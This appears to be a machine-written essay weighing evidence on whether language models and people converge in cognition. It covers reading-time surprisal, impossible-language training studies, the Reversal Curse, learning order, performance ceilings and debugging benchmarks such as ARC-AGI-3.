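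Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether this method was flexible enough to fit any pattern. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". Most researchers think this is because readers have to remember the reporter for longer, not because the verb is less predictable. The best fine-tuned model captured only 22% of this difference, and fine-tuning usually made the fit to ordinary reading worse. The method therefore has limits, though more training data might overcome them.

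These results bear on the convergence view's modest claim that different kinds of learners *can* reach the same cognition. A Transformer's architecture allows it to produce probabilities that mimic the human slowdown, but ordinary training on text did not produce them. GPT-2 acquired them only when researchers trained it directly on human reading times, so the result is no evidence that a model would converge on them without such training.

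Yoshida and colleagues warn that surprisal theory may be unfalsifiable if researchers can train a model however they like until its surprisal fits the data. They suggest restricting the training, for example by allowing only as much text as a person encounters, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing interpretations. The same problem affects comparisons between LLMs and people, because someone who wants to show that they match can always train the model on the human results.

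If surprisal theory is right about reading times, the garden-path results count against the claim that ordinary LLMs and people assign words the same probabilities. If it is wrong, people might assign the same probabilities as the model but slow down to repair their first interpretation. That would be a difference in processing, because a Transformer that only predicts the next word can't go back and change its analysis of earlier words. Readers' eyes sometimes jump back to earlier words, but as Michaelov and Levy note, researchers still don't agree on what causes these jumps.

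## What models can learn, and what they were expected never to do

Comparisons of reading times and errors test models that have already learned. Researchers have also predicted what would be easy or hard for models to learn, and where they would stop improving. The linguist Noam Chomsky, for instance, thought that LLMs can learn languages that children can't. Children acquire only certain kinds of language, and no known language reverses its sentences or puts a verb's ending four words after the verb. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition call languages with such rules impossible, and think innate biases stop children from acquiring them. In a 2023 article, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that LLMs "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If so, LLMs lack an inductive bias that people have, which would be good evidence for the difference view.

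### Impossible languages

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by rewriting English text under various rules and training new copies of GPT-2 on each version. Some rules shuffled the words, and others reversed all or part of the sentence. A third group moved a marker that shows whether the verb is singular or plural. In the control version, the plural marker, P, came straight after the verb, as in "They clean P his very messy bookshelf". In the impossible version it came four words later, as in "They clean his very messy bookshelf P".

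The researchers compared the models' perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal in natural-log units. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by shuffles that used one fixed order for each sentence length. Reversed text was only slightly harder than its control, and the counting rules made very little difference. The researchers also swapped activity between sentences with singular and plural subjects and found that the counting models tracked the subject in the same way as the control model, although the control model learned to do so sooner.

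Any learner would show some of these gaps. A random shuffle adds unpredictability that nobody can remove. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so if only one order made sense originally, shuffling adds about 21.8 bits to the sentence, or 2.2 bits per word. Reversal adds nothing, because the probability of a sentence is the same in both directions:

$P(a)\,P(b \mid a)\,P(c \mid a,b) = P(c)\,P(b \mid c)\,P(a \mid b,c)$

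The same holds for any reversible rewriting. An ideal predictor would predict English and reversed English equally well, so extra difficulty with reversed text is evidence about the learner. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the impossible languages that were hard for GPT-2 are more complex or random, and that GPT-2 learned several others almost as easily as English. The objection is right about random shuffles. Fixed shuffles are reversible, but their rule is complicated, and a model reading from left to right must predict words before the sentence's length is available.

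Hunter (2025) argues in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones* that a learner can follow the control rule by counting too, because the marker comes zero words after the verb. Linguists think the rules of human languages refer to constituents, meaning phrases such as "his very messy bookshelf", so it would be fairer to compare the counting rule with one that puts the marker after the verb's whole object, however many words that contains.

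Later experiments with GPT-2 have produced conflicting results. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. In 11 of them, GPT-2 predicted the real language better than every altered version throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference. But GPT-2 predicted real Russian, Turkish and Arabic less well than English with its words shuffled in groups of three, so perplexity doesn't separate possible from impossible languages in general.

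In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) found no consistent preference. They tested six rules in nine languages, and GPT-2 did better on the real version in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Many of the differences were tiny, and a count of wins gives them the same weight as large ones. They also split text only at spaces, whereas Yang and colleagues used tokenizers that break words into fragments. Ziv and colleagues accept that such choices could affect the outcome, but argue that a real bias shouldn't depend on them so heavily.

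*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a large gap in the other direction. GPT-2's final error was 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text. The runs lasted only about 150 steps, so the gap may reflect how fast GPT-2 learns early on more than what it can eventually learn.

Larger models have less trouble learning impossible languages. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained models of several sizes on rewritten English. The table shows how much each rewriting rule raised perplexity relative to its control.

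| Rule | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. However, the Qwen models had already trained on 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so they only had to learn how the new text differed from a language they knew, rather like an adult learning to read mirror writing. Most of the improvement comes between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, which differ enormously in prior training. The much larger Qwen model improves comparatively little on the smallest one.

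The evidence on whether people can learn "impossible" languages is mixed. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes a study of Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, who tried to learn an invented language called Epun. Neither he nor the control groups learned its rules that ignored sentence structure. In a later brain-scanning study, people did apply rules based on word position, but activity in Broca's area, which is associated with grammar, fell when they did so and rose when they applied structural rules. People may therefore learn word-position rules as puzzles rather than as language. Neither study used Kallini and colleagues' languages, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-2's.

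Chomsky's claim was too strong, since some impossible languages are harder for GPT-2 to learn. There is decent support for the weaker claim that models have little of the resistance to reversal and counting that linguists attribute to children. Chemla and Nefdt add that LLMs learn something inhuman even from ordinary English. For a question such as "The capital of Australia is", researchers can often find a string of nonsense that produces the right answer more reliably than the English does. But they find these strings by searching systematically with the model itself, and nobody can run such a search on a person.

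### Facts that work in one direction

Suppose a model trains on the invented sentence "Ida Holm composed *Salt Harbour*". Gradient descent makes "Salt Harbour" more probable after "Ida Holm composed". It does not directly make "Ida Holm" more probable after "*Salt Harbour* was composed by", because the model was never trained to predict her name from those words. This would explain the Reversal Curse that Long cites, which Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023. The curse is easy to miss with famous facts, since the training text usually contains them in both directions.

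In Han and McClelland's comparison, people and models learned an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill, for example Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley, Roosevelt. They saw true-or-false statements only about neighbours in the ranking, and each pair of names always came in the same order. Someone might learn that "Lincoln is better than Einstein" is true without ever seeing "Einstein is worse than Lincoln". The test covered all ten pairs in both orders, so people and models had to reverse statements and combine them, for instance to compare Lincoln with Kennedy.

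The fine-tuned models recalled every statement they were trained on but scored at chance on the reversed ones. Over the whole test, they scored 79% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and 73% when it didn't. People scored 90% and 86% in the same two cases. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the researchers excluded 18 of the 72 participants for not learning the original statements well enough, while every model learned them well enough.

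Of the remaining 54 people, 37 said they mostly kept the whole ranking in mind during the test. They were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others and took roughly the same time on every kind of question. The others slowed down on reversed statements, which suggests they were turning them around as they answered. People don't automatically know a fact in both directions either, but they can often work out the reverse when they need to.

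Llama 3.1 could also do this when the information was in its prompt. When the prompt gave the ranking as a single line, the model answered almost perfectly and wrote about the same amount of reasoning for every kind of question, much as people who kept the ranking in mind took about the same time to answer each kind. When the prompt gave only the statements each question required, the model wrote more if it had to chain more of them together. The curse therefore does seem to come from how training stores facts.

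The three models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. A current model could avoid the curse by searching the web, or by writing out everything it remembers about composers until it comes to Ida Holm. A correct answer reached this way would not mean the curse had gone. To find out whether it persists in the weights, researchers would have to teach a model a new fact in one direction and ask for the reverse without allowing searches or written reasoning.

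### How much experience, and in what order

On the chess statements, people took about ten rounds of practice to pass 90% accuracy. Fine-tuned models took 35 rounds, and models with the statements in their prompt took two. Whether LLMs learn faster than people therefore depends on whether we count fine-tuning or learning from the prompt. The speed of fine-tuning also depends on settings the researchers chose.

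Learning a whole language through pretraining takes far more text than a child hears, but models can learn some things about language from a child's amount. Yang and colleagues trained models on about ten million words of English or the equivalent in other languages, which they compare to a child's first two to five years. That was enough for the models to predict most real languages better than altered versions of them, although predicting real Italian better than scrambled Italian requires much less than speaking it.

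The right comparison is also unclear. The extra text an LLM receives may stand in for the evolution that shaped a child's brain. Chemla and Nefdt point out that an LLM would then be better seen as a model of many human generations than of one person. Slow learning also doesn't imply a different result.

Comparing the order of learning avoids some of these problems, because two learners can go through the same stages at different speeds. In a 2023 study that Chemla and Nefdt describe, Evanson and colleagues found that a language model's learning stages overlapped considerably with children's. Like children, the model learned to match verbs with their subjects in simple statements before it could do so in questions or embedded clauses. But simple statements are shorter and contain fewer nouns that could be mistaken for the subject, so many different learners might master them first. It would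 be more revealing if both temporarily made the same unusual mistake, especially one that didn't appear in the training text.

Chemla and Nefdt give another reason for caution about such matches. Training optimises a model's weights, but developers also try huge numbers of designs and keep those that do best on tests, many of them tests of language. Suppose only 5% of designs shared some human bias. Among 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one shared it would be $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. If developers then kept that one, its resemblance to people would be little evidence of how often different kinds of learners converge. This worry applies less to the order in which models learn, since developers mostly select for final performance.

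### A ceiling for copies

If LLMs copied their abilities from human text, as Levine suggests, we might expect them to level off near human ability and show little creativity. Some people who accepted this explanation drew both conclusions.

A model that only imitates people can still be more accurate than they are. Suppose 101 pupils answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. A model that learned to predict their answers and always gave the more common one would be right about 98% of the time. This works because the pupils' errors are independent, and errors they shared would not cancel out. LLMs are also already better than people at guessing the next word, which is what imitating text requires.

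In software, models have at least reached the level of skilled people on many tasks. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably. People can do all of these tasks, so the results don't show that models have passed a human ceiling.

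Mathematics is a better test, because no one has already written down a new theorem. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to judge how much of the work matters. If even a modest share holds up, it will be hard to argue that LLMs can only recombine what people have already written.

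Other evidence on creativity is less favourable to the models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for a machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome when tested on one of the papers. The study covers only two papers, and developers have released stronger models since, but it suggests that models can become competent at engineering well before they develop good judgement about research.

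*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a comparison of stories that people and five models wrote about sequences of film images. The human stories scored 0.50 for coherence, and the models' stories scored between 0.32 and 0.45. The human stories were also less predictable, which Lappin says may support the intuition that people write more originally. But the researchers measured predictability with language models, which may just be better at predicting text written by similar models.

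None of this evidence cleanly tests the copying explanation, because the leading models were also trained with reinforcement learning. A model could copy human methods in pretraining and go beyond them afterwards. The prediction that LLMs in general would stop near human ability looks wrong, at least in mathematics, but copying could still explain what pretraining does. To test that, researchers would need to check whether a model that has only been pretrained stops near human ability.

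### Debugging an unfamiliar system

By the standard faul_sname set in 2023, the snap-judgement idea fails if a language model can natively debug a complex new system by developing and using a detailed model of how that system works. The language model has to do this without add-ons such as a Python interpreter, because faul_sname regarded GPT-4 with an interpreter as a different kind of system from GPT-4 alone.

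The coding agents of 2026 debug complex software, but they rely partly on tools, usually running the program, reading the result and trying again. Requiring them to debug "natively" is therefore a demanding condition. Human programmers would struggle to meet it, since they also run the program to see what happens.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the "new system" in faul_sname's test. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, no leading model scored above 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features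 for managing what the model keeps in its context. The model was the same in both cases, so much of the difference came from the surrounding software.

These results make it implausible that current systems only produce snap judgements. They don't show that the systems meet the exact condition, because an agent can fix a bug or win a game by trial and error without understanding how the program or game works. A more direct test would be to change one part of a program the agent has just repaired and ask it, before it runs anything, what will now go wrong. An agent with a detailed model of the program should predict the consequences, including some in parts it never had to repair.

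If a model passed that test without tools, faul_sname's account would be false, but the result would give little support to the difference view. People also build detailed models of unfamiliar systems when they have time to think. We would then need to compare the model's deliberation with human deliberation instead of human snap judgements, and we would still have to find out whether the two work alike.

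### Skills and gaps as evidence

A model that passes a supposed limit may do so by a different mechanism from the one people use, just as a pupil who multiplies by halving and doubling can get the same marks as one who multiplies in columns. Reinforcement learning increases this concern because it rewards any method that reaches the right answer, whether or not people use it.

A study by Jang and colleagues, described by Lappin, shows that people and models can give similar answers but respond differently to context. People and models rated how natural sentences sound, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. Earlier work had found that reading a passage first pulls people's ratings of a sentence towards the middle of the scale. Looking at a picture first had almost no such effect on people, but it did affect the models. Lappin suggests that people can disregard the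 picture, whereas models keep it as part of the context for the sentence. The different effect of pictures is better evidence of a difference in processing than a low correlation would have been.

Gaps in skill can mislead in the same way. Lappin also describes a test that uses sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where "holds" has to agree with "man". Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that several Transformers did worse than chance on sentences of this length, which people generally manage. But the people in such experiments had received instructions and the models hadn't, which could explain what looked like a basic difference in how the two handle nested phrases. When Andrew Lampinen put two example sentences in the prompt, a model with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people, and one with 70 billion did better on almost all the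 structures.

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. One group of critics asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. They gave the question to Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the answer the critics had wanted and added that it depends on whether "glart" takes its subject and object in the same order as "please". They warn against assuming that the present shortcomings of research on language models are permanent. Even a lasting gap in performance would need an explanation before it counted as evidence of different cognition, since people with the same kind of brain also differ greatly in what they know, how much they have practised and how much they can hold in mind.
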